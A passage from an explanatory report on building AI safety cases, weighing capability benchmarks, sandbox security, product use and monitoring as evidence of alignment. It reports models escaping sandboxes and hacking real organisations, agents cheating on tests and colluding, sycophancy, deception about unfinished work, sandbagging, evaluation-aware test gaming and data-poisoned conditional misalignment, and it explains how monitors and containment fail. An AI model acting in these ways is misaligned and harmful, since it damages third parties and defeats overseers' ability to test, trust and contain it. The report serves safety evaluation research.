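so d has to exceed c by more than 2e. Here the thresholds would have to be more than 20 points apart, and they are only 10 apart. The developer could narrow the error with better testing, or use separate tests for the two claims. It shouldn't use the low end of the range for danger and the high end for competence.

A testing method can also be cautious for one claim but not for another. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro between 10 and 200 attempts at each cybersecurity challenge and counted the challenge as solved if one attempt succeeded. This is sensible when the claim is that the model lacks a capability, because a criminal can keep trying. But a model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and is almost certain of one in 200. The resulting score could badly mislead someone who used it as evidence that the model does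 security work reliably.

Google also had to decide how to score two challenges that the model had solved through unintended shortcuts. Its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly, so they counted both, for a total of 11 out of 12 hard challenges. Counting them was cautious because a higher score made the model look more dangerous. For a claim about competence, the cautious score would have been 9, which leaves both out. The score of 11 passed the alert threshold, but Google concluded that the model was below the critical level because it completed none of 13 harder challenges from start to finish.

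Inconsistent success is harder to interpret. One success in 200 hacking attempts may be enough to do harm, but a model that attempts stealth and is caught the other 199 times has probably failed. Google DeepMind treated inconsistent results as a reason for placing Gemini 3.1 Pro below the misalignment threshold. That is reasonable for stealth but less so for awareness, since a model may be able to fail at changing its settings many times without arousing suspicion.

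A developer that reuses a capability result needs to check whether the original testers tended to overestimate or underestimate the capability when they were unsure. A product team and a safety team can err in opposite directions even when both are careful.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Conversely, some tests that developers present as evidence of alignment mainly measure capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used measurements to try to settle a dispute at the time about whether this was true of AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The title is their term for presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

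They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value for it became its capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, with scores arranged so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

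| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as an "alignment" measure | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
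| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. By that standard, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench look like capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues say Chatbot Arena does too, though its correlation is slightly below the average. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with capability.

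Treating benchmarks that correlate strongly with capability as separate evidence of alignment is a hidden form of double counting in a safety case. Suppose a developer cites ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench as three signs of alignment. If the benchmarks had nothing in common apart from capability, the correlation between any two would be roughly the product of their correlations with capability. For ETHICS and TruthfulQA, this is 0.822 × 0.812, or about 67%, which is as high as the average for two capability benchmarks. The three results would mostly show that the model is capable, which would also count against any argument elsewhere in the case that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

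The correlation in the bottom row of the table is negative because WMDP tests hazardous knowledge and counts wrong answers as safe. As a model learns more about everything, its scores for ethics and truthfulness tend to rise while its score for weapons safety tends to fall. A developer who averaged all the safety scores could see little change while the model became more polite and more dangerous.

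A safety result can be true even if it correlates highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, that is a real benefit, and a safety case can claim it. But the developer can't treat it as separate from the other benefits of capability, or as evidence that the model would behave well when nobody could check. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, since a test that gave random scores would have one too.

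A better measure can sometimes separate alignment from capability. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy among chat models, because it adds a term for calibration error to one that mostly shrinks as the model gets more answers right. With the calibration term alone, the correlation fell to 20.1%. A developer citing calibration as evidence of honesty should therefore use only that term.

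Ren and colleagues found that scores on a benchmark for moral knowledge rose with capability, while scores on two benchmarks for propensities, MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy, got worse. They warned against relying on the distinction without measuring it. Later results from Google's models fit the pattern, though two generations from one company are weak evidence. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with or without instructions to persuade, but was not significantly better at changing people's minds. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports a notable increase in reasoning related to scheming between the same two generations.

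Other safety scores have hardly changed. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the score on the abstract reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31.1% to 77.1%, while Google DeepMind's automated measures of content safety changed by at most about a third of a percentage point. These measures may be independent of capability, or both models may already have been close to the best possible score. The 2024 correlations came from much weaker models, so a developer using them today should recalculate them with current models and the tests in its safety case.

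## What can security evidence show about alignment?

When a model becomes too capable for an inability argument, its developer can still argue that it could do little harm from where it runs. The evidence comes from security work, which developers do anyway to keep out thieves and intruders. If a model can do deliberate harm outside its sandbox only by being misaligned and getting out, then

P(harm) ≤ P(misaligned) × P(gets out | misaligned)

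As in the inability argument, the risk is low if the last probability is low, however likely misalignment is. Security evidence can therefore show limits on what a misaligned model could bring about, but it does not show that the model is aligned. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) similarly distinguishes alignment, which makes harmful actions less likely, from security, which limits what an AI system can access or affect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that containment and monitoring can catch dangerous actions, but "don't address why the model took such actions in the first place".

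### Five kinds of security evidence

| Kind | Example | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | A list of the accounts that can change test results | The model could not alter its own scores with the accounts it had |
| Protection of weights | A record of everyone who copied or changed the weights | The model in use is the one the testers examined |
| Isolation | A check before each run that the sandbox has no route to the internet | Nothing the model did in the test could affect outside systems |
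| Logs | A record of commands and network traffic | The model did not take certain actions during a certain period |
| Penetration tests | A report from people or models who tried to get out | Attackers with that much skill and time could not get out |

Both companies worked on these controls in 2026. Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI required stronger isolation for any task that runs model-written code and began using its own models to continuously attack its security boundaries.

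None of the claims in the last column is about the model's aims. A sandbox has the same settings whether or not the model inside is aligned, so a report on those settings has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim that the model is aligned.

Unlike most security evidence, logs can show something about alignment, because they record what the model did when it had a chance to misbehave. Suppose 10% of misaligned models would have tried to escape the sandbox during the logged period and left a trace, and no aligned model would have. A log with no such trace then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.9, or 1.11, in favor of alignment, which raises confidence that the model is aligned from 50% to 52.6%. An attempt in the log would count heavily against alignment, even if the sandbox blocked it. A developer who cites the block as evidence that containment works should also cite the attempt in the section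 on alignment.

Containment also limits only harm that requires the model to escape the sandbox. A contained model can still write faulty code or bad advice that people then use. This protection ends when the developer moves the model out of the sandbox. OpenAI relies on sandboxes during research, then on alignment tests and close monitoring once its staff start using a model. Proof that the research sandbox held would not help judge safety at the later stage.

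### How the two arguments become circular

The formula above uses the probability that a misaligned model gets out. Developers' experience is mostly with models that weren't trying to get out, which can make a sandbox look stronger than it is. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its earlier models stopped when they ran into a sandbox's limits, whereas a new one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. The sandbox's good record was partly due to the earlier models giving up. If each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a gap, a model that stops after one attempt gets out in 1% of runs, whereas one that makes 200 independent attempts gets out in about 87%.

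Alignment tests depend on containment in turn. A model that reaches the internet during a test may look up the answers, and one that reaches the scoring system may change its marks. Testers may also have switched off other safeguards because they thought the model was sealed in. An alignment team will therefore often assume that the sandbox held, while the security team assumes that the model wasn't trying hard to leave it. Put together, their arguments form a loop:

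> The model is aligned → it does not try hard to get out → the sandbox holds → the tests inside it are valid → the model is aligned

Each step is reasonable, but the claims could all be true or all be false. A misaligned model might get out unnoticed and tamper with the tests so that it passes them. The loop gives no reason to believe one possibility over the other. Goal Structuring Notation forbids such loops, but a reviewer may miss one that runs through two documents, each listing the other's conclusion as an assumption.

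In the earlier example of a test that unsafe models pass 30% of the time, one pass raised confidence from 50% to 76.9%. Now suppose that 20% of unsafe models would get out unnoticed and fake a pass. The pass rate for unsafe models rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%, and confidence after a pass falls to 69.4%. If half of unsafe models would do this, confidence falls to 60.6%. The developer can't rule this out by pointing to the model's good behaviour, because the test was supposed to establish that.

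The containment argument avoids circularity if it assumes that the model is misaligned and trying to escape. If the sandbox would hold even then, the alignment tests can rely on it, and the containment argument does not rely on the test results.

Containment and alignment are not independent safeguards. Suppose a developer uses one sandbox design for testing and for later work, and there is a 5% chance that it has a serious flaw. If the design is sound, good test results reduce the chance that the model is misaligned from 50% to 10%. If the design is flawed, the test results may be worthless, and the chance of misalignment is still 50%. The chance that both safeguards fail is then 5% × 50%, or 2.5%. This is five times the 0.5% we would get by treating the safeguards as independent and multiplying 5% by 10%.

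### Anthropic's open connection

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open.

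The claim that these environments were isolated was therefore false from the start, and no model had to break out. Anthropic had been running the models without their usual safeguards to measure what they could do, which it says is safe only if the test is properly contained. It had also spent the spring strengthening its own security, but had left out evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Even good evidence about Anthropic's internal networks would not have shown whether the test environments were isolated. The company now asks outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation.

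The open connection also affects what the test scores mean. The models were supposed to break into a practice target, so a run that strayed onto a real company's systems didn't measure what the test was meant to measure. Six runs in 141,006 would barely change an average score. But other runs could have used an open connection to get outside help without attacking anyone, and a reviewer would want to know how many did.

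The effect on the alignment evidence was larger. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' written reasoning described the real systems as part of the exercise. It withdrew that reading in a fuller assessment in September. Its researchers had rerun one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its attack, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

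Anthropic's audits before release had found no sign of misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. The containment failure exposed a gap in the alignment evidence that would probably have stayed hidden if the same tests had been properly sealed.

Sealing a test more tightly can also make it less realistic, which is a problem for developers. When Anthropic recreated the scenario in simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for the newer models' behaviour on real systems, and it's hard to see how a fully sealed test could show how they would behave there.

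The investigation also shows how much the value of logs depends on who searches them and how. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. Finding the known cases again is a good sign that the method works for incidents like those four, but it is weaker evidence that the method works for other kinds, particularly since a Claude model was judging the conduct of Claude models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, has agreed to investigate with wide access to the transcripts.

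One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and so nobody was being harmed. The model and the monitor would have failed for the same reason. A record of network traffic doesn't have this weakness, because the traffic went to real computers regardless of what the model wrote about them.

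### OpenAI's boundary tests

Also in July, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), isolation had already been failing for weeks during training. One team had seen signs of this, but the people who later handled the security response did not understand what the signs meant.

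The failure undermined the test results in two ways. Most of the agents involved had cheated to get the correct answer, so a correct answer was no longer evidence of hacking skill. The statistical independence of the runs had also depended on a security control, and agents that should have worked alone had been exchanging discoveries. If a hundred agents share one agent's discovery, their hundred successes may provide little more evidence than a single success.

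OpenAI tightened its controls over the following weeks, then paused training again in September after another escape. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the upgrades had proved insufficient. An August document listing the new controls could have been accurate in every detail without supporting the claim that models could not escape.

In October the company changed its approach. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and testing, which the company's strongest models then attacked using large amounts of computing power. The models found weaknesses in the virtual machines, the barriers to the internet and the separation between tasks. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, linked the move to offline environments to the series of incidents.

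These findings count against any earlier claim that relied on the boundaries the models got past, and OpenAI would need to check which test results also relied on those boundaries. The findings support a claim about the new boundaries only after OpenAI has fixed the weaknesses and tested again. Still, an attack of this kind is much better evidence than a long period without incidents, because the models were told to look for a way out.

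The model testing the security boundary is also the model whose alignment is in question. Engineers can confirm any weakness it reports, whatever its aims, but if it reports none, the boundary may be sound or the model may be sandbagging. Treating the lack of reports as evidence of security brings back the circular argument, because the security claim again assumes that the model is cooperating. A developer could hide some known weaknesses in the boundary and count how many the model reports, though a clever model might report those and withhold a more serious one. Human experts and models from other companies are a useful check because they are less likely to hold back for the same reason.

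OpenAI also points out that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. Good results from a released model are therefore weak evidence about how an unfinished one will behave, and the containment argument cannot rely on them. In August, OpenAI was strengthening its sandboxes, but it did not treat better security as a substitute for alignment and kept its largest planned training run on hold to gather more evidence of alignment first.

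### When reuse is sound

The best argument for reusing security evidence is that it can remain valid despite mistakes that would invalidate every behavioural test at once. A behavioural test assumes that the model will act in use as it did in the test. A check that a network has no route to the internet relies instead on how networks work, so its result is the same whether or not the model has realised that it is being tested. This makes the two kinds of evidence conceptually independent, as earlier sections use the term. The network check is also concrete, and a second team can quickly repeat it.

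Such evidence is especially useful when behavioural tests have reached their limit. In the earlier example, because of a shared flaw, no number of passed tests could reduce the chance that the model was unsafe below one in six. Suppose separate security work shows that an unsafe model would have at most a 2% chance of escaping. The risk that the model escapes and does harm is then at most 1/6 × 2%, or one in 300. The security evidence lowers the risk of harm without making the reviewer more confident that the model is safe.

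That calculation requires the 2% to hold for a model that is trying to get past the security controls. The attackers in the penetration test should be at least as skilled and persistent as the model, and should include groups working together, since OpenAI's agents cooperated when they were not supposed to. The developer also has to check the environments it actually uses, including any that belong to an outside firm, at the time it uses them. Logs should come from equipment that the model can't alter, and whoever reads them should not take the model's explanations on trust. This last condition matters for security-informed safety generally, but it matters more here because ordinary intruders rarely explain their actions as they go.

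An alignment argument can also properly use security evidence to support the sideclaim that its test results are genuine. Suppose Heron's developer tests whether the model will deceive its users, and network logs show that the sandbox stayed sealed throughout. The developer can cite the logs to show that Heron had no outside help and could not have changed its score, but should not cite them again as separate evidence that Heron is honest. If someone later finds that the connection was open, the developer has to reassess both the deception test and the containment claim.

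## What can product testing and everyday use show about alignment?

Product teams test a model before release and then monitor how it serves customers, so they often have more records of its behaviour than anyone else in the company. Some of these records bear directly on alignment, such as when a model deceives a customer by saying it has finished a job when it hasn't. But product teams mostly see the model in everyday situations, and the worst fears about misalignment concern unusual ones.

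| Evidence | What it can show about alignment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability tests | The model usually does what users ask | Whether its errors are honest mistakes |
| Refusal tests | The model declines harmful requests | Whether it would do harm that nobody requested |
| Sycophancy tests | The model tells users things they don't want to hear | Whether it is honest when more is at stake |
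| User feedback | Which behaviour users notice and dislike | Behaviour they enjoy or can't detect |
| Staged releases | Common problems, while few people are exposed | Rare problems, or ones that need more access |
| Incident reports | A particular failure really happens | How often it happens, and what nobody noticed |
| Records of ordinary use | How often known misbehaviour occurs | Behaviour in situations that haven't come up |

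Accuracy is mostly evidence of capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking gave 78% fewer answers with a major factual error than its predecessor, o3. Better knowledge and reasoning could explain that without any change in the model's aims, since a false answer is only dishonest if the model had reason to think it false. OpenAI measured deception separately, by checking whether answers misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The rate of deceptive answers fell from 47% to 17% on coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't overcome, which is evidence of alignment even though customers also care about deception.

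Refusal tests show less about alignment. OpenAI's recent models scored so close to perfect on its standard test of disallowed requests that the company planned to stop publishing the results. A model with harmful aims of its own could also refuse to give a stranger a bomb recipe, so a refusal is almost no evidence that the model lacks such aims (its likelihood ratio is near 1).

A single well-documented incident can disprove a claim that something never happens. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence, because users complain about what they notice and dislike, and someone whose assistant flatters them may never complain. Staged releases can also miss rare failures. If 10,000 people each have one conversation with a new model, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations is almost certain to appear, but one that occurs once in a million has only a 1% chance of appearing.

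### How much failure-free use is enough?

The figure of 4,603 failure-free demands, which Bloomfield and Littlewood use for a protection system, comes from a short calculation. Let p be the probability of failure on each demand. If demands are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim that p is below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, the developer needs n to be so large that a system right at the limit would have at most a 1% chance of such a clean record:

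0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01

n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,602.9

Rounding up gives 4,603 demands. For small p, the number required is about 4.6 / p, so a claim ten times as strong needs ten times as many demands.

| Failure probability below | Demands needed for 95% confidence | Demands needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
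| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

The probability that a claim is true depends on what the assessor believed before the test as well as on the test results, so "99% confidence" in a claim does not mean that it is 99% likely to be true. Salako and Zhao (2022) set out this distinction in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. The same test record also supports many claims, each at its own confidence level. Littlewood points out that about 4,600 demands without a failure support a failure probability below 1 in 2,000 at 90% confidence, or below about 1 in 6,700 at 50%. A developer who quotes the failure probability without the confidence level therefore tells the reader very little.

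On this arithmetic, a billion conversations without a failure would support a failure probability below about 1 in 217 million. That is impressive, though perhaps less so for a popular product. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* in 2025. If each user had one conversation a week, a failure rate close to that limit could still produce an average of two or three failures a week.

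### Situations that ordinary use rarely reaches

The calculation assumes that future demands will resemble past ones. Suppose Heron behaves well in almost every situation but might falsify the results of a safety test if someone put it in charge of one. If one conversation in 100 million gives it that job, a billion conversations include about ten such cases. Even if Heron behaved well in all ten, and someone checked each of them, the developer could say with 99% confidence only that it misbehaves in fewer than 37% of such cases. If Heron was never given that job, the record has a likelihood ratio of 1 on whether it would falsify results, so it is not evidence either way.

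The overall failure rate is the share of conversations that contain the trigger multiplied by the chance of misbehaviour when the trigger is present. A very low overall rate may therefore just mean that the trigger is rare. It gives a company little evidence that Heron would behave well in safety testing, where every conversation would contain the trigger.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, produced models with this kind of gap. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. They then asked it general questions 100 times each. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make money quickly, or when a user said they were bored on a road trip. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7% when it mentioned a fishing trip. The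 model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models to write insecure code, then tried to repair them with up to 10,000 examples of good conduct in ordinary chat. The repaired models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the coding data. These experiments show that a model can behave well in general conversation and still behave badly elsewhere. They were small and used deliberately bad training data, so they don't show how common such gaps are in commercial models.

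Testers need far fewer conversations to find a failure if they know what triggers it. If one conversation in 1,000 is about fishing and 5% of those go wrong, the overall failure rate is 1 in 20,000. A developer would then need about 92,000 ordinary conversations for a 99% chance of seeing a failure, but only about 90 if every conversation were about fishing.

High-stakes situations are also rare because developers keep them rare. A company gives a new model little power, sees that it behaves well, and then gives it more. The good record is the reason for giving the model more power, but it comes from when the model had less. "Proven in use" rules for car parts address a similar problem by requiring an analysis of what has changed.

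### Failures that come in runs

The other assumption is that failures are independent. Salako and Zhao relax it by adding one number, λ, the probability that a failure on one demand is followed by another on the next. If λ is higher than the ordinary failure probability, failures bunch together, and so do successes.

If a system fails on 1 in 1,000 demands overall and λ is 99.9%, its failures come in runs averaging 1,000, separated by runs averaging about a million successes. It has a 99.4% chance of passing 4,603 tests in a row, compared with 1% if its failures were independent.

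Salako and Zhao consider a sceptical assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance of this sort of bunching and makes the most cautious assumptions consistent with that belief. As successes accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. As in Littlewood and Wright's example, a long perfect record eventually casts doubt on the checker, and also on whether the tests were hard enough.

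The fall to zero seems too pessimistic, because it depends on letting λ reach 1, and a system with λ at 1 that has succeeded once will never fail. Salako and Zhao suggest checking whether other measures, such as the chance of future failure-free operation, are more robust. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), reports that assuming independence sometimes barely changes the result and sometimes changes it too much to ignore. It also reports that a record with no failures can give less confidence than one with some, perhaps because a few failures show that the checker works.

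An AI model could quite plausibly perform well for a long time. Millions of conversations may come from one customer who sends the same form through the model all day, so the developer learns a lot about one situation and little about any other. When a new customer uses the model for a different kind of work, many failures could appear at once. The number of distinct situations in the usage record is a better guide to its value than the number of conversations, though it is much harder to count.

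### When everyday use does reveal something

Ordinary use is good evidence about misbehaviour that occurs in ordinary situations, if someone would notice it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested a way for OpenAI to use such evidence before releasing a model. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing the results of a tool. The study used about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

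The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half between releases. OpenAI's tests built from deliberately difficult prompts were correct in 7. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labeled about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts.

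The method also found a problem that OpenAI had not been tracking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. An audit of simulated conversations would have revealed this before release. But the forecasts could be badly wrong. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of this "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

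They also stated unusually clearly what their audit could miss. They could use 700,000 conversations to rule out new kinds of misbehaviour that occur more often than about once in 35,000 conversations, assuming that the audit catches any new kind that appears at least ten times. The formula for failure-free use, which assumes that someone notices every failure, would have given a limit of about once in 150,000. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

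Better statistical methods can get more information from the same data. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if it hasn't yet produced one. They then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small sample to the riskiest in a much larger one. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. This method can estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm from 500 samples. But the first method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the sample, and the second gives an estimate only for prompts that someone has supplied,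 so neither finds a trigger that nobody has tried.

Records of a model's work inside the company are probably more useful for alignment than customer chats, because the model can do more damage there. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and found no cases at its highest level of severity, which covers coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. If there were 20 million sessions and the monitor catches every case, the rate of the worst behaviour is below about 1 in 4.3 million at 99% confidence. If it catches one case in ten, the upper limit is about 1 in 430,000. OpenAI found that the monitor had flagged everything employees separately reported. This is reassuring about misbehaviour that people can see, but they would be most likely to miss scheming.

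Later that year, internal use exposed a problem that OpenAI's existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use by staff, the model took unwanted actions in pursuit of its tasks. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions over longer tasks and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, since each step could look acceptable on its own.

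OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replay was a sensible check, but it tested the safeguards on the kind of incident they were designed for. Several weeks of renewed use followed without any serious circumvention of the safeguards. This was a more independent test, though a short one.

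### The same score as target and check

A developer who trains a model until a score improves can't treat that score as if it came from a test that played no part in training. In the earlier example, an unsafe model had a 30% chance of passing a test that safe models always pass, and one pass raised confidence that the model was safe from 50% to 76.9%. Suppose the developer keeps adjusting an unsafe model until it passes, and each version has a fresh 30% chance of passing without being any safer. The chance that it passes within ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97.2%. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.03, and a pass raises confidence from 50% to only 50.7%. The adjustments may have made the model safer, but the evidence for that has to come from knowing what they did or from a new test.

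In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

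Before the full release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the current one, and those users seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs ratings, so it used the same kind of signal to help train the model and then to help approve it. A model that has learned to please people will get good ratings whether or not it serves them well. The good ratings may even have been evidence against the claim that the model was not sycophantic, with a likelihood ratio below 1.

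OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it required for release measured sycophancy. The best warning came from expert testers, some of whom felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results, released the update, and later called that the wrong decision. The rollout finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and the company began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since committed to blocking releases because of such impressions, even when the A/B results look good.

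A score can also rise because conduct gets worse. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes training models on tasks they could finish within the rules, but where breaking a rule increased the reward. Rewarding only the finished work made existing violations more common and produced new ones. Violations that increased the reward could become frequent even when such tasks were a minority of the training data. A product team that looked only at completed tasks would have seen an improvement.

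OpenAI trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy, using a sycophancy score as a reward. It reported that the score on a fixed set of conversations had fallen from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, and that sycophancy in early live traffic had fallen by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The live figures are better evidence than the fixed set because they come from new conversations. But if the same grader produced both the reward and these results, none of them would count forms of flattery that it fails to detect.

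The system card's deception results suggest that a model's measured improvement can depend heavily on how closely the test resembles its training. OpenAI had rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting failure when tools were broken or when a user referred to an image that wasn't there. Deceptive answers fell from 61% with o3 to 11% with gpt-5-thinking in a test with broken browsing tools, and from 87% to 9% in one with missing images. On AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer, the share correctly declined rose only from 44% to 53%. The scales differ, so this comparison is rough, but the results are what one would expect if much of the improvement was specific to situations like those in training.

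Anthropic has used real conversations in a similar way. It sampled a million from March and April 2026 and used a classifier to look for sycophancy where people asked for personal guidance. The classifier found it in 9% of those conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage from the study quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic used the work to create training data, and its next model, Opus 4.7, had half the previous rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance. Sycophancy also fell in other domains, which is better evidence of a general change to the extent that the training data left those domains out.

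A developer can protect a check by setting it aside before training starts, using different conversations and preferably a different grader, and keeping the results from the people who adjust the model. This protection weakens with repeated use. If Heron fails the check and the developer retrains it and tries again, the check has begun to serve as a target, and the safety case should state how many versions took the check before one passed.

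## What can make many AI tests wrong at once?

The faults in Heron's tests have been local so far. The thirty-second cut-off was in one program, so the developer could repair it and rerun the tests. Other faults lie in the model, or in tools that nearly every AI developer uses, and these can distort most of the evidence in a safety case at once. A model may recognise tests, or may have learned to give answers that score well with its graders. The AI systems grading it may make the same mistakes it does, and testers may rely on written reasoning that leaves out what matters. Supposedly separate tests may also share data, software or staff.

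### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Test scenarios are often slightly strange, and capable models notice this. If a model then behaves better than it otherwise would, every scenario it recognises gives too favourable a result, and writing more scenarios in the same style does little to correct this.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced this kind of suspicion in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, according to Fortune (2025). A year later, for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and an AI judge scored how far awareness of the test had shaped what the model did. Awareness was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to the system card,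 as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The 13% and the 43% measure different things, so they don't show a threefold rise. A more serious problem, as cheema points out, is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour.

Other companies' models have the same tendency. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

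A small experiment gives some idea of the possible effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But a difference that large would matter a lot. If runs are independent, the chance of seeing no cheating in 20 runs is about one in 4,000 for a model that cheats 34% of the time, and 23% for one that cheats 7% of the time.

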